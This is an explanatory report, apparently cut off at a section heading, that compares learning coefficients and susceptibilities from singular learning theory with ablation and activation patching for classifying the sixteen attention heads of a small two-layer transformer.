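# Comparing learning coefficients and susceptibilities with ablation and activation patching

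## The two kinds of measurement and the small transformer on which they were first compared

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by working out what its parts do and how they affect one another. In a language model, these parts are often attention heads, small units that carry information from one place in a text to another. Researchers can study what a head does in two ways. The more familiar way is to intervene on activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a particular text. A researcher deletes a head's output, or replaces it with the output from another text, and measures how the prediction changes. The other way is to slightly change the network's weights or the mix of data and measure how the loss (the network's prediction error) responds.

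Researchers usually find circuits, groups of components that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation, by intervening on activations. The weight-and-data methods are newer. They come from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, and most of the published work that applies them to language models comes from one research group, Timaeus. These methods group heads whose loss responds alike, and tokens to which the heads respond alike. If such a grouping reflects how the network works, it should match the circuits found by intervention. This is easiest to check in a network small enough that one can list every head and say roughly what each does.

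### A transformer with sixteen heads

The first comparisons used a small transformer that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained for *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Transformers are the architecture behind nearly all current language models. This one has two layers, each with eight attention heads, and about 3 million weights. It has no MLPs, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers of a full-size transformer. They trained it on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text that includes web pages, code, scientific papers, patents, court opinions and emails.

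The network receives text as a sequence of up to 1,024 tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 5,000. It maintains a vector of 256 numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. The vector starts as a code for the token at that position. Each head reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in. After the second layer, a linear map turns the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then normalises these scores into probabilities for the next token.

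A head's query and key weights determine where it attends. The head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position and compares it with the keys at the current and all earlier positions, which gives a set of attention weights that sum to one. This model uses a learned code for each position only when computing queries and keys, and the code lets a head single out a particular token, such as the previous one. The head's value and output weights determine what it carries over from the positions it attends to. Second-layer heads read a residual stream that first-layer heads have already added to, so two heads in different layers can together compute things that neither could compute alone.

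Researchers write a head as layer:head and count from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer. They score a single prediction by its per-token loss. If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ the token that actually comes next and $w$ the weights, the loss is

$$\ell_{(x,y)}(w) = -\log p(y \mid x, w).$$

A network that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and if the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The pair $(x,y)$ is a token in context, and the overall loss $L(w)$ is the average loss over very many such pairs.

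### The induction circuit

The best-understood circuit in models of this size continues sequences that have already occurred once in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Captain Voss" near the top, and the word "Captain" appears again a hundred tokens later. (This example assumes that each word is one token, which is unlikely with a vocabulary of 5,000.) The network can predict "Voss" even if the name never occurs in the training data.

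At the first "Voss", a previous-token head in layer 0 attends one step back to "Captain" and adds information about that token to the residual stream. The vector at that position then encodes both the token "Voss" and the fact that "Captain" came before it. At the second "Captain", an induction head in layer 1 forms a query that matches positions preceded by "Captain". The head therefore attends to the first "Voss", copies the token's identity across and raises the logit for "Voss".

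Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, credit this two-part account to Olsson and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that two-layer attention-only transformers can develop such a circuit. After A B … A, the circuit predicts B. The repeated sequence can also be longer. The circuit needs both heads, because the previous-token head leaves the trace at "Voss" that the induction head matches.

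### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation overwrites a component's output and measures the change in loss. The change on one token in context is the ablation delta, which is positive when the component helps the prediction and negative when it hurts. The average of the deltas over a dataset is the component's ablation score.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation with its output on another, randomly chosen text. Wang and colleagues resample by shifting the saved outputs along within a batch of 25 texts. If a head contributes roughly the same vector whatever the text, later parts of the network may depend on that constant, and zero ablation removes it along with the rest of the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation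 slightly more principled for this reason. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, classes zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction, meaning that it puts the network into states that no real text would produce. Resample ablation inserts an output that does occur in practice, but it brings in content from an unrelated text.

Activation patching is a more controlled form of the same operation. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with an example of factual recall, asking which parts of a model produce "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in".

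1. Pick a second prompt that differs in the one respect of interest, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Read off how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat for the next component.

Activation patching gives each component a number that reflects only the difference between the two prompts. A component that encodes "the answer is a city" behaves identically in both runs, so patching will miss it. Zero ablation would detect it, but would also detect components that matter for any other reason, such as encoding that the sentence is in English.

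The results of activation patching also depend on the direction of the swap. Noising patches activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, to find which components the behaviour needs. Denoising patches clean activations into a corrupted run, to find which components are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show how much the two results can differ. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words, since damage to any of them breaks the prediction. Denoising the neuron alone restores the prediction, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything upstream. The word "Peace" is still missing when only the head is denoised,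 so the prediction isn't restored and the head would not count as part of the circuit by that test. The choice of corruption and metric can also change the outcome, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Patching a head normally affects everything downstream of it, but path patching confines the effect to one connection. Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure how much a set of layer-0 heads matters to head 1:5. They ablated the layer-0 heads and saved 1:5's output. Then they ran the model again on the same text without the ablation, but replaced 1:5's output with the saved one. The rise in loss in this second run measures only what the layer-0 heads contribute through 1:5.

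### The learning coefficient

The second family of methods starts from the weights. Training has settled on some weights $w^*$ at which the loss is low. How precisely do the data pin those weights down? Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned that question into a number. Draw a small ball around $w^*$ and measure the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of all weights inside it whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\epsilon$. As the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks with it, and for small $\epsilon$

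$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, or strictly the local learning coefficient, since it is defined for the neighbourhood of $w^*$. The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$ matter less. In the next two examples $m$ is 1, so the logarithm drops out.

For a network with two weights and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region where the loss is below a tolerance $\epsilon$ is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$. Halving the tolerance halves the area, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is instead $w_1^2 w_2^4$, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so moving from the minimum at the origin along either axis leaves the loss unchanged. The area then shrinks only as $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so halving the tolerance removes 16 per cent of it, and $\lambda = 1/4$. Lau and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits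 needed to specify the weights each time an already small error must be halved.

In a well-behaved statistical model with $d$ parameters, the coefficient is exactly $d/2$, so $2\lambda$ works as an effective number of parameters, which is two in the first example and one half in the second. Neural networks are not well-behaved in this sense, because their weights can change in many directions while the loss barely moves. Those directions add little or nothing to the coefficient, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes it as a measure of effective local complexity. Ordinary curvature would be a worse measure because second derivatives cannot distinguish a direction in which the loss grows as the fourth power from one in which it does not grow at all, as Hoogland and colleagues point out.

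Measuring a volume in 3 million dimensions directly is out of the question, so Lau and colleagues sample instead. They define a probability distribution over weights near the trained ones, the local posterior:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

$L_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples of data. The first term favours weights with low loss, to a degree that $\beta$ controls, and the second keeps the samples close to $w^*$, to a degree that $\gamma$ controls. The estimate of the learning coefficient is then the average rise in loss over this distribution, multiplied by $n\beta$:

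$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

One can check the formula on a basin where the loss is quadratic and $\gamma$ is negligible. Each curved direction then adds $1/(2n\beta)$ to the expected loss, however steep it is, because the samples spread further along shallower directions. With $d$ curved directions the total is $d/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ recovers $d/2$. A perfectly flat direction adds nothing.

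The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. It resembles ordinary training with noise added. At each step the weights change by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{b}\sum_{\text{batch}} \nabla \log p(y\mid x,w) + \gamma\,(w^*-w)\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\eta),$$

where $b$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\eta$ the step size. The gradient pulls towards lower loss, the middle term pulls back to the trained weights, and the last term is random noise. After some hundreds of steps one averages the loss along the way. Wang and colleagues ran four such chains of 200 draws each with $n\beta = 30$, so that an estimate of 15 would mean that the sampled weights had a loss 0.5 higher, on average, than the trained ones.

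It is unclear how accurate the resulting estimates are. The theory assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, which a network in the middle of training almost certainly has not reached. Nobody knows the true coefficient for transformers, and Wang and colleagues claim only that if one head's estimate is higher than another's, its true coefficient is probably higher too. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of volume, says that SGLD-based estimators take many epochs (full passes through the data) to reach equilibrium. If that holds for this model, chains of 200 draws with no warm-up period end well before equilibrium, and the estimates depend in part on the sampler's settings.

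To apply the learning coefficient to individual heads, Wang and colleagues refine it in two ways. For the weight-refined version, they split the weights into those of one component, $v$, and all the others, $u$, then hold $u$ at its trained value and let SGLD change only $v$. The volume in the definition is then a volume of settings of that one head, and the coefficient measures how much information the head's weights contain about the data. For the data-refined version, they compute the loss on a different distribution of text, such as computer code alone. Combining the two gives $\lambda(w^*; v, q')$, the coefficient of component $v$ on the data distribution $q'$. If a head is mostly used for phrases that are rare in code, its coefficient should be lower on code than on the full mixture. An induction head's coefficient should be higher on code, because code is very repetitive.

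### Susceptibilities

A refined learning coefficient gives one number for each component and dataset. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a finer measurement, the susceptibility, from physics. A material's magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation changes when a weak magnetic field is applied. In their version, the data distribution takes the place of the field. They mix a small share $h$ of another distribution $q'$ into the training distribution $q$ and examine how the local posterior shifts.

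The quantity they track is the component's loss, $\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$, where only the weights of component $C$ may move away from $w^*$. The susceptibility is the first-order change in its expected value:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle \phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

The same weight samples can be used for any number of data shifts, because each susceptibility can be written as a covariance under the unchanged posterior. The share $h$ enters only through the loss in the exponent of the posterior. Differentiating the exponential gives a factor of $-n\beta\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old, and differentiating the normalising constant gives the product of the averages of $\phi_C$ and $\Delta L$. The result is $\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L)$.

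The smallest possible shift gives extra weight to a single token in context, and this defines the per-token susceptibility:

$$\chi^C_{(x,y)} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\ \ell_{(x,y)} - L\right).$$

As an invented example, suppose SGLD yields three settings of a head's weights, which raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For one token in context, the loss relative to the overall loss changes by 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Both quantities rise together, with a covariance of about 0.013, so the susceptibility, which is the negative of the covariance, is about −0.013. For another token, the relative loss changes by 0, −0.2 and −0.4. Its prediction improves relative to the rest as the overall loss rises, so the susceptibility is about +0.013.

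Baker and colleagues say that a head expresses a token when the value is negative, meaning that changes to the head that damage the network overall also damage its prediction of that token, as one would expect if the head helps to produce it. They say that the head suppresses the token when the value is positive, meaning that such changes make the token more likely, perhaps because the head favours some alternative. They apply these terms after standardising the values, which includes subtracting each head's average over all tokens, so "expressed" means expressed more than is usual for that head. Both terms are interpretations of a correlation between losses. Baker and colleagues also looked for a relation to the prediction and suppression neurons that other researchers had identified from direct effects on the logits, but found no simple one in a preliminary investigation.

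Baker and colleagues average $\phi_C$ over samples in which only the head's weights move, but average $\ell_{(x,y)} - L$ over a separate run in which all the weights move, so their estimate is not exactly the covariance of two columns from one run. For the per-token values, they used four chains of 100 draws and a batch size of 16, which is half the draws and a quarter of the batch size they used for whole datasets.

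Susceptibilities and learning coefficients are more closely related than their definitions suggest. The expected value of $\phi_C$ is, up to the factor $n\beta$, the weight-refined learning coefficient of the component, so a susceptibility is a kind of rate of change of that coefficient as the data shift. Nothing comparable holds for ablation and patching. They make a large change to one activation, on one text at a time, while the posterior samples make small changes to weights that apply to every text.

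For each model, Baker and colleagues collect the values in a response matrix, with tokens (or datasets) as rows and components as columns, and look for structure in the whole matrix. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) has since done something similar with Pythia-14M, a somewhat larger public model.

### What each head does

The small transformer is convenient for a comparison because it has no MLPs, so its sixteen attention heads are nearly everything between the input and output embeddings. Wang and colleagues classified each head by its behaviour at the end of training, after about 50,000 steps.

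| Type | Heads | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token just before; 0:1 especially in proper nouns, 0:4 in dates and runs of spaces |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost entirely to the current token; role not fully understood |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue repeated sequences; 1:6 leans towards patterns common in code |
| Multigram, Dyck | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Closing brackets and quotation marks (0:7, 1:5); paired constructions such as "neither … nor" (1:3) |
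| Multigram, other | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Memorised phrases, such as "years ago" (1:0) or "prevent … from" (1:4) |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens. It is an n-gram if the tokens are adjacent and a skip n-gram if other tokens may come between them. Dyck heads are named after the Dyck languages of formal grammar, which consist of correctly matched brackets. Baker and colleagues count five heads in this model's induction circuit: the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head 0:5.

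Some of these labels are better supported than others. "Multigram" was originally the class of heads left over after Wang and colleagues had picked out those with a distinctive attention pattern, and they justified the name by the kind of prediction that gets worse when such a head is ablated. All the labels are based on attention patterns and mean ablations, not learning coefficients. When a weight-based method reproduces these labels, it agrees with ablation. That agreement is a real finding, but it does not by itself establish that either method is right about the network.

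The numbers in the table also come from a single training run. Wang and colleagues trained three more models the same way from different random starting points, and the same types of head appeared in different places. One run had its induction head at 1:0, and another had two, at 1:1 and 1:3. Two of the four runs developed only one induction head and one previous-token head. Every run had a current-token head, and the remaining heads all appeared to be multigram heads.

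## What a change of data and a change of activation each measure

Susceptibilities measure the effect of a change in the training data, while an ablation changes an activation as the network runs on one text. Both depend on how the network's predictions change when one component changes, so a little algebra is enough to work out when they should rank tokens alike and to find simple cases in which they rank them in opposite orders.

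### Estimating a response without retraining

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a head would respond if the training data contained slightly more computer code. The direct way is to change the data, sample the local posterior again and compare the two averages. The covariance formula makes the second round of sampling unnecessary.

A share $h$ of code multiplies the posterior density at each setting of the weights by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}$, apart from normalisation, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on code minus the loss $L$ on the original data. An average under the new data is therefore a reweighted average over the samples already drawn. For small $h$, the reweighting reduces to the covariance formula, which is Lemma 2.2 of Baker and colleagues:

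$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L).$$

Weight settings that do well on code count for more in the average of $\phi$ when the mixture contains more code. If those settings also tend to have a high $\phi$, the average goes up. To estimate the change, a researcher who has saved the weight samples only has to compute the loss on the new data at each one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies susceptibilities to reward models (networks that score answers by how much people would prefer them), calls this link between variation across samples and response to new data the static fluctuation–response relation. In physics, the same relation predicts a magnet's response to a weak field from how its magnetisation fluctuates without one.

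The covariance is linear in $\Delta L$, so the susceptibility to a whole dataset is the average of the per-token susceptibilities of its tokens. Baker and colleagues used this identity to check their estimates. They had mixed in a tenth of each dataset, so the averaged per-token values should have been ten times the dataset values. The fitted slope was 9.794, with a correlation of 0.958 across heads and datasets. Because the identity is exact, this agreement shows that sampling noise did not dominate the estimates, but it doesn't test whether the local posterior is the right distribution to sample.

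The lemma also doesn't cover what would happen if the network were trained further on the new data. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes this distinction. A susceptibility describes an average over weights near the current ones, whereas that paper measures what a network does when training continues. It adds that researchers can repeat a training run to see how much the response varies, but a posterior average has no independent continuations to compare. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to choose the tokens that most strongly engage the induction circuit, then gives those tokens more or less weight in training to influence how the circuit forms.

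### A part of the rate of change of the learning coefficient

The susceptibility resembles a rate of change of the refined learning coefficient as the data shift, but the two are not equal, and in their appendix Baker and colleagues say only that they are "related". The product rule shows what is missing. On the mixed data, the coefficient of component $C$ is $n\beta$ times the average of $L^h(w) - L^h(w^*)$, where $L^h$ is the loss on the mixture. Adding code changes both the posterior and the loss inside the average, so

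$$\frac{d\lambda}{dh} = (n\beta)^2\chi + n\beta\,\langle \Delta L(w) - \Delta L(w^*)\rangle.$$

The averages here are over samples in which only the weights of $C$ vary. The susceptibility accounts for the shift of the posterior. The remaining term is the average change in $\Delta L$ as the weights move away from $w^*$, which need not be small. The two terms can cancel, as in the one-weight example below, so a head can have a clear susceptibility to a dataset while its learning coefficient does not change to first order.

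### Every change to a component's weights is also a patch

On the side of activations, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give an identity that connects the two families directly. Let $u$ be a change to the weights of component $c$, and let $\Delta o_c(x;u)$ be the resulting change in the component's output on text $x$. Then

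$$p_{\theta(u)}(\cdot \mid x) = p_{\theta_\star}^{\mathrm{patch}[\Delta o_c(u)]}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The left side is the prediction of the network with the changed weights. The right side is the prediction of the original network with the change $\Delta o_c$ added to the component's output. The two are equal because the rest of the network depends on the component's weights only through its output. Each later component receives the same input in both cases and applies the same function to it, so it produces the same output, layer by layer up to the final logits.

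The identity holds only if the patch covers the component's whole output at every position in the text. Ji and colleagues confirmed the identity numerically in Pythia-1B, a public language model with about a billion weights. They took sampled weight settings for one MLP and one attention head, restored the original weights and patched in the changed outputs. For the MLP, the patch reproduced every log probability exactly. For the head, the largest discrepancy was about 0.00002, which they attribute to the order of the floating-point operations.

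However, many patches cannot be reproduced by changing the weights, because a single weight change would have to give the patched output on every text. Zero ablation of a head can be done this way, and Ji and colleagues do it by setting the head's output weights to zero. But a weight change generally cannot replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, because no single setting of the weights would make the head behave on each text as if it were reading another one. Mean ablation may not be reproducible either, for the same reason.

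The methods all measure how predictions depend on a component's output, but they change that output differently. An ablation makes one large change towards zero, the mean or the output on another text, whereas a sampler makes many changes in random directions, which the researcher averages over. Learning coefficients and susceptibilities also pool the loss over many texts, even when a susceptibility concerns a single token, because the component's loss $\phi_C$ is an average over the whole data distribution.

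The sampled changes are supposed to be small, but whether they are depends on the sampler. When Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on Pythia-1B with the standard software's settings, the weights in the median chain ended up about three times the size of a typical weight away from their trained values, or seven times with a larger step size. None of the chains ended inside the region where the model's predictions stayed close to those of the original model. The algebra for small displacements does not apply to samples like these.

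A learning coefficient does not measure the size of an effect, even when the samples are well behaved. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight $\theta$, trained to the value 1, and a Gaussian output with mean $s\theta$ and variance 1. Its learning coefficient is 1/2 for any positive $s$, because the data constrain one direction. Setting the weight to zero changes the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of $s^2/2$, which is 0.005 for $s = 0.1$ and 50 for $s = 10$. Estimates at a finite temperature do partly reflect the steepness of the loss, which is one reason they can still rank components roughly as ablation does.

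### Why the token's gradient drops out

The calculation below shows how far a per-token susceptibility should agree with an ablation delta. It is original to this report. It uses only standard facts about Gaussian averages, but assumes that the losses are close to quadratic over the range the samples cover.

Let only the component's weights move, by a random displacement $x$ that has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$. If the trained weights are a minimum, the overall loss has no slope there and rises by

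$$\phi_C = \tfrac12 x^\top H x,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A single token is under no obligation to be at its own minimum. Its loss changes by

$$\ell_{(x,y)}\text{ change} = a^\top x + \tfrac12 x^\top G x,$$

where $a$ is the token's gradient and $G$ its Hessian.

The gradient term has no covariance with $\phi_C$. For every displacement $x$, the opposite displacement $-x$ is equally likely. The overall loss is the same for both, while $a^\top x$ has opposite signs, so the contributions cancel. For the quadratic terms, $\mathrm{Cov}(x^\top H x,\, x^\top G x) = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(HSGS)$, where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Putting this together,

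$$\chi = -\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(HSGS) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(HSHS).$$

The last term is the same for every token, so standardising removes it and leaves $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(HSGS)$. This depends on how sharply the token's loss curves in the directions where the overall loss also curves, but not on which way the token's loss slopes.

The sampler's settings determine which directions contribute most. For a quadratic loss, the local posterior has covariance $S = (n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$. In a direction where the overall loss has curvature $\kappa$, the token's own curvature is weighted by $\kappa/(n\beta\kappa+\gamma)^2$. This weight is largest at $\kappa = \gamma/n\beta$, which is 10 for Baker and colleagues' settings. Very steep directions contribute little because the samples barely move along them, and nearly flat ones because the overall loss hardly changes along them.

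An ablation delta is different. If $\delta$ is the weight change that implements the ablation, the delta is approximately

$$a^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta.$$

The gradient now enters at first order, so it is the dominant term for a mild ablation, which only slightly reduces the component's output. Shrinking an ablation makes the delta depend even more on the gradient, so overly large ablations alone do not explain the disagreement.

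This applies to ablation deltas on the token that came next. Ji and colleagues instead measure both the ablation and the weight change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions. That divergence is zero at the trained weights and never negative, so its gradient there is zero. Both measurements therefore start at second order, and the remaining difference is that an ablation probes one direction while the learning coefficient averages over all of them. This comparison is more likely to find agreement, but the divergence does not show whether the component helped or hurt the prediction.

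Two complications limit how well the formula describes published susceptibilities. The gradient cancels only if $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely. The local posterior of a real network need not have this symmetry, because the loss may rise faster on one side of the trained weights than on the other. The other complication is the estimator of Baker and colleagues, which subtracts a product of averages from two different runs. Relative to a true covariance within the component, it adds

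$$\langle\phi_C\rangle_C\left(\langle \ell_{(x,y)}-L\rangle_{\text{all}} - \langle \ell_{(x,y)}-L\rangle_{C}\right),$$

where the subscripts indicate whether all weights or only those of $C$ move. The average over all weights is the same number for every head. It therefore adds a pattern over tokens that all heads share, scaled by each head's own average rise in loss. This term need not be small, because moving 3 million weights can change a token's loss far more than moving one head.

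### A head with one weight

Consider a head with a single weight whose trained value is 1, and let $x$ be the displacement from that value. The data contain two tokens in context, A and B, in equal numbers. Up to constants, their losses are

$$\ell_A = -x + \tfrac12x^2, \qquad \ell_B = x + \tfrac32x^2.$$

The average of the two losses is $L = x^2$, which has its minimum at $x=0$. Training has stopped there because increasing the weight would lower token A's loss and raise token B's at the same rate.

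Ablating the head sets the weight to zero, so $x=-1$. This raises the loss on A by $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ and the loss on B by $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$. Measured by ablation, the head helps with both tokens and matters three times as much for A as for B.

For the susceptibilities, let $x$ have variance 0.01, so that the samples typically stray about 0.1 from the trained value. The component's loss is $\phi = x^2$. Relative to the average, the token losses are

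$$\ell_A - L = -x - \tfrac12x^2, \qquad \ell_B - L = x + \tfrac12x^2.$$

The terms in $x$ have zero covariance with $x^2$. The variance of $x^2$ is $2\times0.01^2 = 0.0002$, and half of that is 0.0001, so $\chi_A = +0.0001$ and $\chi_B = -0.0001$. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the head expresses B and suppresses A, which reverses the order that ablation gives.

Both results are correct. One can confirm the susceptibility by changing the data. If the loss alone keeps the weight in place, with $\gamma=0$, a variance of 0.01 corresponds to $n\beta = 50$. Now let a share $h$ of the data consist of extra copies of A. The loss becomes $(1-\tfrac h2)x^2 - hx$. Its minimum moves to about $x = h/2$, in the direction that lowers A's loss, but this raises $\phi$ by only about $h^2/4$, which is zero to first order in $h$. The basin also becomes slightly shallower, because A's loss curves less than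 B's, and the variance of $x$ grows from 0.01 to about $0.01 + 0.005h$. So the expected value of $\phi$ initially rises at a rate of 0.005 per unit of $h$, and dividing by $n\beta = 50$ gives 0.0001 again. The susceptibility therefore measures how much more loosely the weight would be constrained with more A, but does not capture the weight's shift towards the value that minimises A's loss.

The learning coefficient does not reflect even the change in the constraint, because it is 1/2 for any one-weight quadratic basin, steep or shallow. In the product-rule formula, the susceptibility contributes $50^2\times0.0001 = 0.25$, and the average of $-x-\tfrac12x^2$ contributes $50\times(-0.005) = -0.25$, so the total is zero.

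The gradient drops out because of the choice of $\phi$, not because the perturbation is a change of data. The lemma holds for any quantity that depends on the weights. If we track the loss on A instead of the overall loss, the response to extra copies of A is $-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_A, \ell_A - L)$, or about −0.01. This is a hundred times larger in magnitude than $\chi_A$, and nearly all of it comes from A's gradient. Baker and colleagues note that susceptibilities of this kind are a Bayesian form of influence functions, which estimate how one training example affects the prediction on another. These susceptibilities measure a direct effect on a prediction, but they no longer involve a component's loss.

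A low correlation between ablation deltas and per-token susceptibilities, such as Baker and colleagues found, is therefore not evidence that either was measured badly. The example proves only that the two can differ. Whether they do in a given network depends on whether tokens with steep gradients also tend to have high curvature, which the algebra does not determine.

### When the checkpoint is not a minimum

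The cancellation of the gradient depends on the overall loss having no slope in the component's weights, which is doubtful for a network that is still training. Suppose that it has a gradient $g$ and that the samples remain centred on the checkpoint. The part of the susceptibility that depends on the token is then

$$-g^\top S a - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(HSGS).$$

A token whose gradient points the same way as the overall gradient now gets a more negative value, so it looks more strongly expressed. These are the tokens that would improve if the head were trained further.

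If training in the one-weight example stops at 0.9 instead of 1, with the same variance around that point, $\chi_A$ becomes −0.0017 and $\chi_B$ becomes +0.0017. Both signs flip, and the values are seventeen times as large. If training overshoots to 1.1, $\chi_A$ is +0.0023. The ablation deltas for A in these two cases are 1.395 and 1.595, close to the original 1.5. So a small distance from the minimum can change the sign of a susceptibility while having little effect on an ablation.

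If the sampler is free to drift, the gradients in the formula are those at the centre of the samples. The extra term disappears if the chain settles at the minimum, but a strong pull back to the checkpoint preserves it. Learning coefficients have the same problem. Ji and colleagues point out that estimates of the coefficient can be negative when the starting point is not a minimum. They avoid this by using the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which has a minimum at the checkpoint by construction.

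### Use on an input and response to data

An ablation delta measures how much a prediction depends on what the head currently adds to it, compared with the chosen replacement, when the rest of the network is unchanged. It does not measure how the head's weights would respond if the data contained more text of that kind. In the example, an ablation delta for A mixes the token's slope with its curvature, and only the curvature affects how tightly the data constrain the weight.

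A susceptibility measures a response to a change of data, which may not show whether a prediction depends on the head. If we add to the example a token with loss $-5x + x^2$ that is too rare to affect the average loss, ablating the head raises that token's loss by 6, four times as much as for A. Yet its susceptibility is exactly zero, because its curvature equals the average. A second rare token, whose prediction does not depend on the head, has an ablation delta of zero but a susceptibility of +0.0002, twice as high as A's. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the head suppresses this token, but the susceptibility is positive only because the head's weights matter less for this token than for the average one. A positive susceptibility therefore does not establish that a head makes a prediction worse, nor does a value near zero establish that the prediction does not depend on the head.

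## Sorting attention heads by learning coefficient and by ablation

At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wang and colleagues presented the first direct comparison of the two families of methods on the heads of a trained network. They sorted the sixteen heads of the small transformer once by which predictions got worse when they ablated each head, and once by how each head's learning coefficient changed during training. The two sortings match well in layer 1 and less well in layer 0.

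### Labels from ablation

Previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 and induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 were already known from their attention patterns. To find out what every head does, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated it, searched 100,000 samples of training text, and kept the 1,000 tokens in context whose loss rose most. They also recorded where the head had been attending at each of these tokens. A program then tried four templates in a fixed order and assigned the token to the first one that fitted:

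1. **Induction pattern.** The token completes a sequence that has already occurred in the text. For an induction head, the earlier copy of the token must also be what the head attends to most.
2. **Dyck pattern.** The token closes a bracket, quotation mark or paired construction, and everything since the opening is correctly nested. It does not matter where the head attends.
3. **Skip n-gram.** The token fits an entry on a prepared list, such as "prevent … from".
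4. **n-gram.** The stretch of text from the most-attended token up to the predicted one occurs in at least two of the tokens in context.

The order of the templates affects the result, because every Dyck pattern is also a skip n-gram and counts as Dyck only because that template comes first. The last template is very permissive, because if a head attends mostly to the current token, the stretch is only two tokens long and any pair that appears twice qualifies. The skip n-gram list is partly fitted to the data, since Wang and colleagues collected its verb phrases by reading the affected tokens, and they expect it still misses quite a few. The templates, with some further inspection by hand, covered almost all of the tokens for every head, but this is less impressive than it sounds given the permissive last template and the partly fitted list.

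Each head is labelled by the pattern that explains the largest share of its tokens, however small that share is. This works very well for 1:5, where 98% of the 1,000 tokens are Dyck patterns. For 1:3 the figure is 43.2%, with another 32.6% skip n-grams. Head 0:7 is labelled a Dyck head, though only 23.4% of its tokens are classified as Dyck patterns. Wang and colleagues read the rest of its tokens and found many that the program had misclassified, for instance because it did not distinguish opening from closing quotation marks, and others that resemble brackets, such as capitalised text set off by runs of spaces. Most of the remainder looked like skip n-grams. The label may well be right, but it depends more on their reading than on the program. The paper describes 1:4 inconsistently, both as the one head mainly involved in skip n-grams (43.6%) and as one of the heads devoted almost entirely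 to n-grams.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a stricter test on similar models. In a replication note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis describes replacing a head's attention scores with an idealised version of what the head supposedly does, then checking how much of the loss increase from ablating the head this recovers. For the previous-token head, substituting exact previous-token attention recovered 99%. This test measures how much of a head's contribution its label accounts for, whereas the templates classify only the 1,000 tokens, out of a very large number, on which the head matters most.

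### Groups from learning coefficients

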